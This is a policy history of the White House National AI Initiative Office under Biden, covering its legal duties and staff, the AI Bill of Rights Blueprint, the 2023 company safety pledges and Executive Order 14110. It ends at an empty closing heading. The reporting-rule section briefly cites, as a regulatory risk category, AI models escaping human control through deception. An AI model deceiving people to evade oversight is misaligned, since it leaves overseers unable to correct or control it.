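# The National AI Initiative Office under President Biden and Executive Order 14110

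## The office's legal duties, directors and staff

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office (NAIIO) is a small White House office that helps coordinate federal research on artificial intelligence. Congress called for it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 (the 2020 Act), which took effect on 1 January 2021. The first Trump administration opened the office on 12 January, eight days before its term ended, so the office spent nearly all of its first four years under President Joe Biden.

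Under Biden, the White House's AI work went well beyond coordinating research. It published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in 2022, collected safety pledges from leading AI companies in 2023, and issued Executive Order 14110, Biden's main order on AI, in October 2023. One criticism of this record is that policy on AI's harms displaced the research work for which Congress had created the NAIIO. Assessing that criticism requires distinguishing the NAIIO's work from that of its parent office and the rest of the White House, starting with the NAIIO's legal powers and the size of its staff.

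The National AI Initiative Office was part of the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the President's science office. Congress set up OSTP in 1976, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2023). OSTP advises the President and tries to coordinate the many agencies that fund research. It does much of that coordination through the National Science and Technology Council, a cabinet-level body of agency heads that dates from 1993.

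Under Biden, OSTP had six policy teams, including one for technology. OSTP listed the NAIIO separately from these teams, among the bodies it "houses or supports", alongside similar offices for quantum science and nanotechnology. AI policy from OSTP therefore did not necessarily come from the NAIIO.

### What the law gave the office

The NAIIO's role in law is much more modest than the one the White House announced, which was to oversee and implement the national AI strategy and serve as the "central hub" for federal coordination in AI research and policymaking. Section 9412 of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, where the 2020 Act is codified, requires the OSTP director to establish the office and appoint its head, and gives that head four duties.

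One of the NAIIO's legal duties is to provide "technical and administrative support" to two committees. The Interagency Committee consists of federal agencies and does the actual coordinating. The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) consists of outside experts chosen by the Secretary of Commerce from universities, companies, civil society groups and federal laboratories. NAIAC advises the President and the NAIIO itself on many subjects, including American competitiveness, the balance of research funding, legal rights and progress toward artificial general intelligence.

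The secretariat work was slow to start. Congress wanted NAIAC's first report within a year of 1 January 2021, but the committee did not meet until May 2022, and NAIAC (2023) delivered its first formal report sixteen months after the deadline. In that report the members thanked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, for administering the committee, so the NAIIO evidently did not do this work alone. The workload also grew in the committee's second year, when NAIAC held public sessions nearly every month, according to its *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Year Two Insights Report* (2024).

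The office must also serve as the government's point of contact on federal AI activities, so that agencies, companies, universities, nonprofits, professional societies and state governments can exchange "technical and programmatic information" with it. Talking to AI companies clearly falls under this duty, but it is less clear that getting promises from them does.

The office's next duty is "regular public outreach to diverse stakeholders, including civil rights and disability rights organizations". This matters for the charge of displacement because the duty was in force before Biden took office, so civil rights did not enter the office's work only with his appointees. The duty is limited to outreach and does not give the office authority to write anti-discrimination policy.

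Last, the director must promote federal agencies' access to the technologies, best practices and expertise that come out of the national AI research effort. For example, if federally funded researchers build a better way to test medical software, the office should help the agencies that run hospitals learn about it.

### What the law kept back

Section 9412 gives the director only those four duties of support, answering questions, outreach and promotion. It does not let the office issue rules, give orders to agencies, or approve or block projects. An agency that ignored the NAIIO's advice would not violate the section. The Act also expressly bars anyone working under it from directing, approving or interfering with an intelligence activity.

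Lynne Parker, the office's first director, seems to have held a similar view of who should regulate. In October 2022, two months after leaving, Parker said that agencies with authority to regulate particular uses of AI should work out what rules those uses need, MeriTalk reported.

The limited planning and budget powers went to the Interagency Committee. The OSTP director co-chairs it, and the other chair rotates every year among representatives of the Commerce Department, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Department of Energy. The White House gave the role of Interagency Committee to the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which it had launched in 2018. This made the NAIIO the junior body, and ACM SIGAI, the AI group of a computing society, told its members at the time that the Select Committee would oversee the new office.

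Congress requires the committee to write a strategic plan for AI research and update it at least every three years. The plan must cover long-term funding, data, computing facilities and training, as well as research on ethical, legal, safety, security and bias questions. The committee must also propose a coordinated AI research budget each year, so that the balance of spending across agencies matches the plan's goals.

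The committee can only propose a budget to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which assembles the President's budget request, and Congress then decides what to spend. The NAIIO's staff could draft the plan and press agencies for their figures, work that can greatly shape a document. But if the plan set the wrong priorities or the money never came, responsibility would lie mainly with the committee, OMB and Congress, not the NAIIO.

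The charge of displacement is harder to state than it first looks because the office never controlled a research budget, but it could still lose the attention of its director and staff.

### Who ran it

Parker was a computer scientist who had taught at the University of Tennessee for more than twenty years. She joined OSTP in 2018 and became a deputy United States chief technology officer in November 2019. FedScoop's *National AI Initiative Office launched by White House* reported that she kept that title when she became founding director of the NAIIO. She stayed on when the administration changed a week later.

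Her new superior, the mathematician and geneticist Eric Lander, became OSTP director on 2 June 2021, after she had arrived, according to the Wikipedia article *Office of Science and Technology Policy*. He resigned in February 2022 and left on the 18th. The Congressional Research Service notes that the press mostly attributed his resignation to breaches of the administration's rules on workplace conduct. For the interim, OSTP split his job between Alondra Nelson, a deputy director, who became acting head of the office, and Francis Collins, a former director of the National Institutes of Health, who became acting science adviser to the President.

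Parker was still director of the NAIIO on 25 May 2022, when she signed the White House article *Bridging the Resource Divide for Artificial Intelligence Research* (Parker, 2022). She left in August, about six months after Lander.

The stated reasons for Parker's departure were ordinary. FedScoop's *White House Deputy CTO and National AI Director Lynne Parker to step down* (2022) reported that the university had lent her to the government under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets federal offices borrow staff from universities and state governments. OSTP said that the loan had lasted four years and that she would return to Tennessee for the new academic year. Neither her announcement nor OSTP's statement gives evidence that she left over policy. She later returned to a White House science role under Trump, who chose her as executive director of the President's council of science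 advisers and counselor to the OSTP director, according to Axios' *Trump names picks for key science and AI posts* (2024).

No one immediately replaced her as NAIIO director. The Senate confirmed Arati Prabhakar as OSTP director on 22 September 2022, and she took up the post on 3 October, giving OSTP a permanent head again while the NAIIO still had none. OSTP published the Blueprint that month.

The NAIIO's first senior appointment after Parker was Mark Latonero, who became deputy director around the start of February 2023, in what MeriTalk called a new position. He came on loan from NIST, where he had worked on the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that NIST had released the week before to help organizations find and reduce the risks of their AI systems. In a LinkedIn post, he described himself as part of OSTP's Technology team and its Science and Society team, helping to advance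 policy on the "socio-technical implications" of new technologies, meaning how they affect people and institutions. If he spent most of his time on this policy work across OSTP's teams, that would support the displacement charge, but his job description is weak evidence of how he spent his time.

Deirdre Mulligan, a law professor at Berkeley, became deputy chief technology officer in about March 2023, judging by Cooper (2023), *Deirdre Mulligan Named OSTP Deputy Chief Technology Officer for Policy*. Perez, reporting for MeriTalk, wrote that Mulligan took over from Parker, but she took over only that post, not Parker's other job as director of the NAIIO. Two months after her appointment, NAIAC still counted the director's post as vacant. Perez described Mulligan's role at the NAIIO as "the principal adviser", while FedScoop's *Deirdre Mulligan appointed White House deputy chief technology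 officer for policy* called her "a principal adviser". Mulligan said she would help to advance the privacy and equity priorities in the Blueprint.

Wade Shen became the next director sometime between May 2023, when NAIAC described the vacancy, and 2 October, the date of a staff list that gave his title as director of the NAIIO and senior adviser to the OSTP director (OSTP, 2023). On 17 August, Axios (2023) named him as one of the deputy chief technology officers working under Mulligan, who was by then principal deputy. The vacancy therefore lasted at least nine months and at most about fourteen, and ended before Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October.

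The choice of Shen suggests that the administration was still interested in research. According to *Wade Shen*, a speaker biography from the biotechnology trade group BIO, he had run AI and hardware programs at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and led research on language technology at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. He later moved to ARPA-H, the government's health research agency.

Karen Kornbluh, a former ambassador and internet policy specialist, succeeded Shen at some point after October 2023; neither director's biography gives the date. She served until January 2025 as both principal deputy chief technology officer and director of what Silicon Flatirons' *Amb. Karen Kornbluh* calls the National AI Office. According to that biography, she led implementation of the executive order in that role. Latonero had also left to lead international work at the AI Safety Institute in the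 Department of Commerce.

Each of these directors had a second title. Parker was a deputy chief technology officer, Shen a senior adviser to the head of OSTP, and Kornbluh the principal deputy chief technology officer. This makes it hard to tell which work they did as director of the NAIIO. It is unclear from the biography, for example, whether Kornbluh led work on the executive order for the NAIIO or for the chief technology officer's team, and perhaps nobody there distinguished between the two.

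### How many people, and how much money

NAIAC's May 2023 report gives the fullest public account of the office's staff. It said the NAIIO had operated for most of its existence with "three full-time equivalent (FTE) detailed employees, nine advisors in total". A detailed employee is a civil servant on loan from another agency, which usually keeps paying their salary. A full-time equivalent is one person's full working hours, however many people share them. The most natural reading is that nine people gave the office some of their time, adding up to three full-time jobs, though the wording is ambiguous.

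On either reading, the office was tiny, while NAIAC, the committee that advised it, had 26 members. NAIAC was well placed to know how many staff the office had, since Parker, Mulligan and Nelson had all briefed its members and Latonero had helped with the report. But NAIAC was also asking for more resources for an office that existed partly to serve it, so its judgment that three staff were too few deserves a little more caution than its count.

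A few people must have done a great deal of the office's work. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, a senior policy adviser in the office for more than two years, co-chaired the task force on a shared national computing resource for AI research and oversaw the 2023 update of the research plan, according to NSF, which later hired her. Of the more than 130 people on OSTP's October 2023 staff list, only Shen and Latonero have the NAIIO in their titles. Others on the list may well have worked for it under general titles such as "senior policy advisor". The list also includes Ben Buchanan, assistant director for cybersecurity and artificial intelligence, whose title does not include the NAIIO.

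NAIAC recommended that the President and OSTP immediately appoint a director for the office, and that the President or Congress fund at least six full-time staff. It wanted permanent employees rather than people on loan. It warned that the office could not keep up with its statutory work without a director and more staff.

The committee wanted the new staff to know "trustworthy AI governance and executive branch coordination", and did not mention experience in running research programs. NAIAC also proposed a Chief Responsible AI Officer, who could sit in the NAIIO or OMB and would put principles for trustworthy AI into practice across the agencies. It referred to the NAIIO's "oversight responsibilities", which are difficult to find in section 9412. The committee, which Congress had created to advise the office, thus wanted it to take on more governance work. If the office's work did shift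 that way, it was partly because of the committee's advice.

The NAIIO was short of money from the start. The Congressional Research Service compared it with other offices that coordinate research across agencies and reported fiscal year 2020 budgets for three older ones: $8.1 million for the climate research office, $4.4 million for the computing and networking office, and $2.9 million for the nanotechnology office. Participating agencies fund these offices jointly, usually in proportion to how much of the relevant research they support.

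The NAIIO had no budget. The figures for similar offices come from the year before it opened, so they show only what such offices normally get. The President's request for all of OSTP in fiscal year 2024 was just under $8 million, slightly less than the climate coordination office alone had received four years earlier.

The NAIIO had no budget partly because it was new. The National Quantum Coordination Office, which was also new, had no budget either, but it had five people on loan from agencies in August 2022. The Congressional Research Service observed that NAIAC's request, for a staff of six, would bring the NAIIO up to about that level.

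The wording of the law probably did not help. For the quantum office, Congress wrote that the agencies' funds "shall be made available" each year. For the NAIIO, it required only that the OSTP director estimate what the office needed, list what each agency had agreed to contribute, and send both to Congress with the President's budget. OSTP did not fully meet even this requirement for fiscal year 2023. The NAIIO and the computing and networking program published a joint budget supplement in November 2022 and said it met the NAIIO's reporting obligation, but the Congressional Research Service found that the required estimate of the office's needs was missing.

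## The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the 2023 company commitments

The NAIIO had no budget and the equivalent of three full-time staff, so it was poorly equipped to lead a major White House policy. Two such policies came before Executive Order 14110: the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which OSTP published in October 2022, and the voluntary commitments that AI companies began making in July 2023. Another part of OSTP produced the Blueprint. The commitments also seem to have come from outside the NAIIO, though the evidence for that is weaker.

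### How the Blueprint came about

The idea came from Eric Lander, then director of OSTP, and Alondra Nelson, then its deputy director for science and society. Their *Wired* essay, *Americans Need a Bill of Rights for an AI-Powered World* (Lander and Nelson, 2021), argued that Americans needed protection from powerful technologies, much as the original Bill of Rights had protected them from a powerful government. Lander and Nelson wanted people to know when AI influenced a decision about their civil rights, and to have some recourse when an algorithm harmed them.

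They also suggested that the federal government could enforce these rights by refusing to buy software that failed to respect them, requiring its contractors to do the same, or adopting new laws and regulations. Lander told a Stanford conference that autumn that the bill of rights would be a basis for regulation and legislation, TechTarget (2021) reported.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) then spent a year collecting opinions. According to the appendix of its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), OSTP co-hosted six panel discussions, held two listening sessions that drew about 300 people, and received 130 responses to a request for information on biometric technologies such as facial recognition. It met with Google, Meta, Microsoft and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce as well as civil rights groups, but the panels' co-hosts were all think tanks, foundations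 and advocacy groups.

Lander resigned partway through the project, and Nelson finished it. OSTP published the Blueprint on 4 October 2022, the day after Arati Prabhakar took over as director, so she could have had little influence on its contents.

The Blueprint has no named authors, but there is little doubt that OSTP's Science and Society division produced it. Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer (2022) wrote in *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a post that accompanied the release, that they had led the year-long process. Nelson headed the division, Ami Fields-Meyer was its chief of staff, and Sorelle Friedler was assistant director for data and democracy. The biometrics request also directed questions to an official outside the NAIIO, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who was OSTP's assistant director for science and justice. In *International AI Policy* (2024), a transcript from the Washington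 think tank CSIS, Ben Buchanan, by then the White House special adviser for AI, credited "Alondra Nelson and the team" at OSTP with leading the effort.

The Blueprint mentions the NAIIO only in two endnotes, which cite pages it published on ai.gov. One page listed federal agencies' uses of AI, and the other held the 130 responses on biometrics. The public record therefore shows that the NAIIO hosted some of the evidence, but not that it helped draft the Blueprint. Lynne Parker or her staff may well have commented on drafts, since the NAIIO was part of the office that wrote the Blueprint.

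Karen Kornbluh, a later director of the NAIIO, gave welcoming remarks at the consultation's first panel long before she joined the office. She was representing the German Marshall Fund, a think tank.

### What the Blueprint asked for

The Blueprint covers automated systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities, or access to critical services, whether or not they use AI in a strict sense. A simple scoring formula that decides who gets a job interview would count, because simple tools can do the same harm.

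One of OSTP's examples was a hiring tool that had learned the features of a company's mostly male employees. The tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". An employer who chose to follow the Blueprint would have to apply five principles when using such a tool.

Under "safe and effective systems", the employer would test the tool before using it, compare its results with those of the recruiters it was meant to help or replace, and be prepared to drop it.

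Under "algorithmic discrimination protections", the employer would check whether the tool rejected women more often than similar men. It would also look for proxies, which are data that reveal a trait such as sex even after someone deletes the trait itself. The word "women's" is an obvious proxy, and the name of a women's college is another. The employer should remove the proxy or choose a model that produces a smaller disparity. If neither worked well enough, it should reconsider using the tool.

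"Data privacy" would limit the employer to the information it strictly needed for hiring. OSTP treated employment as a sensitive domain, like health and criminal justice, so the employer should not sell applicants' data. "Notice and explanation" would require it to tell applicants that software was helping to judge them, and why it rejected them if it did. Under "human alternatives, consideration, and fallback", applicants could opt out of the automated process where appropriate and ask a person to review a rejection.

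The discrimination principle applies most directly in this example, but without the notice principle, a woman the tool rejected might never learn she had anything to challenge.

### Why it bound nobody

An employer could ignore the Blueprint without penalty, although existing civil rights laws against sex discrimination in hiring still applied. The Blueprint states in its legal disclaimer that it "does not constitute U.S. government policy" and creates no rights enforceable in court. OSTP has no general power to regulate employers, so it could hardly have made the Blueprint binding by itself. It acknowledged that some of the protections would need new laws or policies.

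The Blueprint was much weaker than the 2021 proposal. HR Policy Association's *White House Issues Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), a post from a group representing human resources executives, described even the word "blueprint" as a step back from the original plan. That seems right, since Lander and Nelson had suggested using the government's buying power, but the Blueprint placed no conditions on what agencies or contractors could buy.

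Any binding action would have to come from agencies with their own legal powers. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key Actions to Advance Tech Accountability* (2022) listed several such steps. The Department of Labor, for example, was increasing enforcement of rules that require employers to report certain surveillance of workers. The list also included guidance on hiring algorithms and disability that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Department of Justice had issued in May 2022, five months before the Blueprint. The announcement was therefore partly a collection of work already under way.

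The main complaint in Congress was that the Blueprint caused confusion. In January 2023, Frank Lucas and James Comer, the Republican chairmen of the House science and oversight committees, wrote to Prabhakar that the Blueprint and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework were sending conflicting messages about federal policy. Of the two documents, Congress had required only the NIST framework by law.

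The Blueprint presents the NIST framework as one way to put its own principles into practice, so it is hard to argue that OSTP meant to compete with NIST. But companies still had two overlapping federal guides to read, with different scopes and vocabularies, and no obligation to follow either.

Civil rights advocates worried instead that the Blueprint asked too little of the government. Upturn, a technology and justice campaign group, objected that the disclaimer seemed to give police and national security agencies "a different, softer set of rules and principles", according to The Nexus of Privacy's *White House Releases a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights"*. Upturn was already familiar with the project because one of its staff had spoken on an OSTP panel.

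OSTP replied in the same disclaimer that these agencies remained subject to courts, to privacy and civil liberties oversight, and to existing policies such as a 2020 executive order on trustworthy AI in government. But that order does not apply to national security or defense uses, for which agencies had their own ethical principles. Upturn's objection also has merit because it was strange to loosen the Blueprint for police use of AI when wrongful arrests based on facial recognition were among the harms OSTP used to justify it.

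### What the companies promised in 2023

The company commitments followed the November 2022 release of ChatGPT, which made the most capable AI models a much more urgent subject in Washington. *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, says that Biden told AI executives at a May 2023 meeting that they were responsible for their products.

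On 21 July the White House announced pledges from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple signed in July 2024, which brought the total to sixteen.

The companies pledged to have both employees and outsiders "red-team" their models, which means deliberately attacking or misusing a system to find its weaknesses. WilmerHale noted that the tests would cover misuse, effects on society, and national security dangers such as help with biological or cyber attacks.

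On security, the companies promised to treat model weights, the numbers a model learns during training, as core intellectual property, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). A thief who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it, and can try to remove its safeguards.

The companies also agreed to share information about managing AI risks, according to *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) by EPIC, a privacy advocacy group. They would develop watermarks or similar signals to identify AI-generated audio and images, and publish reports on their systems' capabilities, limitations, and appropriate uses.

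The July 2023 commitments about particular models applied only to generative models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any other model then on the market. They would not have covered the hiring tool in the Blueprint.

The Blueprint and the company commitments differ mainly in the harms they address. The Blueprint is rights policy, which deals with discrimination, loss of privacy and unfair automated decisions. Its focus is the effect on a person, so even a crude tool is a serious problem if it wrongly denies someone a job. The commitments are mostly frontier safety policy, which deals with the severe harm that the most capable models could cause if they were misused or out of control, even if they have not yet hurt anyone.

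The Blueprint and the company commitments do overlap. The companies also promised research on bias and privacy, and watermarks address deception more than catastrophe. The Blueprint has a principle on safety, but OSTP illustrated it with failures such as tracking devices that stalkers had misused and a hospital model that raised false alarms about sepsis, which are very different from the threat of biological weapons.

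At the CSIS event in December 2024, the interviewer asked Buchanan about a panelist's view that the Blueprint and the executive order read as if a different administration had written Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security. Buchanan replied that the same people had written all three documents and that they were consistent, according to CSIS. Whether they are consistent is a matter of judgment, but his claim about who wrote them is doubtful for the Blueprint, because only one of the three officials who signed the post announcing it, Fields-Meyer, was still on the staff list that OSTP compiled in October 2023.

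### Whether the companies kept their word

The pledges included no penalties, and the White House had no direct way to punish a company that ignored them. Breaking a public promise might still have brought some legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that deceive consumers.

The most thorough check came in 2025, when Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani published *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They broke the eight commitments into detailed criteria and scored all sixteen companies on what each had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

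The study measured only public evidence, so the eleven companies that scored zero may still have protected their weights, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security in detail. Still, a promise that outsiders cannot check is a weak public safeguard, and the White House had not required the companies to report how they were keeping their promises.

### Who negotiated the commitments

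*White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press report carried by PBS, describes the safeguards as "brokered by President Joe Biden's administration", which is too broad to identify a negotiator. The Associated Press gave more detail in June 2023, when it reported that the office of Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, was preparing the government's next steps on AI, with senior officials meeting two or three times a week, and that the administration wanted commitments from companies. Bruce Reed, one of Zients's deputies, led much of the White House's AI work in this period.

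The chief of staff's office therefore probably directed the effort. It is less clear who negotiated the terms with the companies, and whether Zients or Reed did so personally.

Buchanan is another plausible participant, and the NAIIO could easily get credit for his work by mistake. He worked on technology at the National Security Council, was on OSTP's staff list in October 2023, and was in the chief of staff's office by the end of 2024. None of these jobs was at the NAIIO, so the pledges would not be the NAIIO's work even if he helped to negotiate them while at OSTP.

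These accounts don't mention the NAIIO taking part in the talks. It could have played a supporting role, since its legal duties included exchanging technical information with companies.

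## What Executive Order 14110 assigned, and to whom

The Blueprint and the company commitments were voluntary. Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, had more force because a President can direct most federal agencies. Its text, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is mostly a list of assignments, each with a responsible official and usually a deadline. Harris and Jaikaran (2023), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, counted more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal bodies.

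The main assignments outside research funding were these, with deadlines counted from the day Biden signed:

| Task | Responsible official | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Identify where the government most needs AI staff (section 10.2) | Directors of OSTP and OMB | 14 December 2023 |
| Convene a task force to speed up AI hiring (10.2) | Deputy chief of staff for policy | 14 December 2023 |
| Convene a council on agencies' own use of AI (10.1) | OMB director as chair, OSTP director as vice chair | 29 December 2023 |
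| Make developers of the most powerful models report to the government (4.2) | Secretary of Commerce | 28 January 2024 |
| Issue guidance on agencies' own use of AI (10.1) | OMB director, in coordination with the OSTP director | 28 March 2024 |
| Write a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA (4.4) | OSTP director | 27 April 2024 |
| Write guidelines for developing and testing AI safely (4.1) | Secretary of Commerce, through the NIST director | 26 July 2024 |
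| Submit a draft national security memorandum on AI to the President (4.8) | National security adviser and deputy chief of staff for policy | 26 July 2024 |
| Publish guidance for federal contractors on discrimination in AI hiring (7.3) | Secretary of Labor | 29 October 2024 |

The list includes both frontier safety policy, such as the reporting rule, and rights policy, such as the guidance on hiring. The order assigned none of these tasks to the NAIIO.

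Biden could not spend money that Congress had not provided, and he could make demands of private companies only under a law that Congress had already passed. The order only encouraged independent regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission, to act.

### What AI developers had to report

Biden based the reporting rule on the Defense Production Act, which gives the President certain powers over industry for national defense. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department what plans they had to train very powerful models, who held the model weights, how they protected those weights, and what their red-team tests had found.

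The order defines the models of concern partly by their dangerous abilities, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. Biden also wanted reports on planned models, whose abilities nobody can test yet, so he set a temporary threshold that a company could calculate in advance. It applied to models that used more than 10^26 operations (individual arithmetic steps) in training. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

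Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days.

Computing power is a crude measure of danger, since a smaller model could also have harmful abilities. Commerce could change the thresholds after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence.

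The rule made compulsory some of what companies had promised in July 2023, but it did not require them to get approval before releasing a model. The reports went to the government rather than the public, so even full compliance would not have raised companies' later scores for public evidence on protecting their weights.

The White House reported that by October 2024, companies had told the Commerce Department about their test results, training plans and computing clusters. In September 2024, the department had proposed a regulation that would require them to report every quarter.

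### Rules for the government's own AI

Biden had much more direct power over agencies' own use of AI. He had the OMB director chair a council of agencies to coordinate this work, with the OSTP director as vice chair. OMB also had to write guidance requiring each agency to appoint a chief AI officer and take minimum precautions when its AI could affect people's rights or safety.

Harris and Jaikaran date OMB's guidance to 28 March 2024, exactly 150 days after the order and the last day allowed.

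The guidance required federal agencies to follow parts of the Blueprint, which had been nonbinding in 2022. Biden told OMB to base its precautions on the Blueprint and the NIST framework. These precautions included checks for discrimination, notice that an agency was using AI, and human review of harmful decisions. If a federal agency used a hiring tool that marked down the word "women's", it would now have to look for the problem and deal with it. The order placed no such duty on private employers using the same tool, though Labor's guidance would advise those that were federal contractors.

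Buchanan similarly said at the December 2024 CSIS event that the order had taken much of the Blueprint's vision and made it more concrete, though with a narrower scope. That description fits OMB's guidance well, but the reporting rule for powerful models has no real equivalent in the Blueprint.

For the hiring drive, the OSTP and OMB directors chose the areas where agencies most needed AI specialists, and the deputy chief of staff for policy convened a task force to help recruit them. Agencies had hired more than 250 by October 2024, according to the White House.

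### The White House AI Council

Section 12 of the order created a separate body, the White House AI Council, to coordinate AI policy across the government and make sure agencies carried out the order on time. OMB's council dealt only with agencies' own use of AI.

The deputy chief of staff for policy, then Bruce Reed, chaired the White House AI Council. Its 28 other named members included most of the Cabinet, the national security adviser, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the directors of OMB, NSF and OSTP, but not the director of the NAIIO.

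The Council now had the policymaking part of the "central hub" role that the White House had announced for the NAIIO in 2021. The NAIIO would have struggled with that job, because such a small office could hardly make a Cabinet secretary meet a deadline. The chief of staff's office had a much better chance. Buchanan told CSIS that the government moves much faster when that office cares about something, which is believable even though he worked there.

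The NAIIO could still have taken part in the council, because members could send someone in their place and the chair could invite the heads of other offices or set up smaller groups. Arati Prabhakar, the OSTP director, could have sent Wade Shen, who was running the NAIIO when Biden signed the order, but there is no sign that she did.

In May 2023, five months before the order, NAIAC proposed a senior White House council on emerging technology. Like Biden's Council, it would have sat above the individual agencies, but it would have covered more than AI. The similarity is weak evidence that Biden took the idea from NAIAC, since an order with more than 100 tasks needed somebody to coordinate it anyway.

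Biden departed further from NAIAC's advice on other points. The committee had suggested a single chief AI officer, but the order put one in each agency. NAIAC had also requested staff for the NAIIO, and the order provided none of them.

### Where the NAIIO fits in

The order does not mention the NAIIO or the two committees it supports, NAIAC and the Interagency Committee. Biden gave tasks to some obscure bodies, such as the Chief Data Officer Council and a Transportation Department council on new technology, so the NAIIO was not simply too small to include.

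The order has a few indirect links to the office. It takes its definition of AI from the 2020 Act, which created the NAIIO. The Act defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by humans. The order also required the Department of Homeland Security to publish a guide for foreign AI experts on AI.gov, where the NAIIO had published documents. Biden told NSF to base a pilot of shared computing for researchers on the advice of a task force that Tess deBlanc-Knowles of the NAIIO had co-chaired.

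Of these links, only the task force reflects substantial work by someone at the NAIIO, and she did that work before President Biden issued the order.

Prabhakar could also have passed some of OSTP's work under the order to the NAIIO. The order mentions the OSTP director often, but mostly just to require other officials to consult or coordinate with her. The Attorney General, for example, had to consult her on a report about AI in criminal justice. She shared the lead on a few tasks, such as choosing priorities for AI hiring, but the only major task she led alone was the framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA.

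### OSTP's framework for synthetic DNA

Laboratories order custom DNA from commercial suppliers for ordinary research. Biden wanted suppliers to check these orders because AI could make the material easier to misuse. He gave the OSTP director 180 days to write a framework for the checks, in consultation with eight other officials, including the Secretaries of Defense and of Health and Human Services.

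OSTP released the framework on Monday, 29 April 2024, two days after the Saturday deadline. In its announcement, *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), the office recommended that suppliers screen their orders but did not claim any power to require it.

Agencies that funded life sciences research would put pressure on suppliers by requiring funding recipients to buy only from those that followed the framework. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a federal health department page, this requirement also covered machines that make DNA inside a laboratory.

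The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) noted that the federal government funds an estimated 75% of life sciences research. A supplier that refused to screen could therefore lose many American customers without breaking any rule itself.

A weakness of the framework was that suppliers certified their own compliance. In September 2024, OSTP clarified that someone with authority at each supplier should sign a statement of compliance and update it every year. OSTP also gave researchers until April 2025 to meet the new buying rule.

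Trump rescinded Biden's order before that date, but in May 2025 he told OSTP to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, Senator Jon Ossoff (2026) wrote to the OSTP director that it was still unclear whether the office had done so.

The White House issued a replacement DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a post by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear and biological threats. Under the new policy, NIST will test the screening systems, so the government will no longer have to rely on suppliers' claims about them. Recipients who break the rules can lose access to federal funding for up to five years. The policy still does not cover privately funded laboratories, so the group wants Congress to pass a law for the whole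 market.

It is unclear which OSTP staff worked on the 2024 framework, because OSTP's announcement names none. *NSTC/OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, lists it as a joint document of OSTP and the National Science and Technology Council. *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance*, a page from the DNA supplier Eurofins Genomics, credits a fast-track group set up by that council. The page is a weak source because it gets the date of Biden's order wrong, but a group of officials from several agencies would make sense for this task. Neither source mentions the NAIIO, and biosecurity specialists seem more likely to have done the work.

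### What agencies completed before the order ended

On the order's first anniversary, the White House announced that agencies had completed on schedule every action due by then, "more than one hundred in all". Buchanan repeated in December that they had finished everything on time. Both claims came from the people responsible for the work, though outsiders could check many of the actions because agencies had published the results.

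A completed action could be minor. The Secretary of State only had to consider changing certain visa rules, and could complete that task without changing anything, while OMB had to write rules for the whole government. Some work was not due yet, such as the new AI research institutes that NSF had until April 2025 to establish.

The announcement credits OSTP with the DNA framework but does not credit the NAIIO with anything in its sections on safety, rights, research and federal hiring. The clearest evidence that the office took part is still the biography of Karen Kornbluh, its last director under Biden, which credits her with leading the order's implementation. Since Reed chaired the council that oversaw implementation, she probably led OSTP's share of the work or helped manage it day to day. The biography does not show that the NAIIO's own staff were involved.

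Trump's campaign had promised to revoke the order, and he did so on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. Six weeks earlier, Buchanan had predicted at the CSIS event that the new administration would keep far more of Biden's AI policy than it dropped, though he expected disagreement about AI in some domestic agencies. Trump's White House eventually made the DNA policy stricter, which gives Buchanan's prediction some support.

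The rescission removed the legal basis for the White House AI Council, which the order had created, but it did not abolish the NAIIO, because that office was established under the 2020 Act, which only Congress could repeal.

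## Did policy on AI's harms displace the office's research work?

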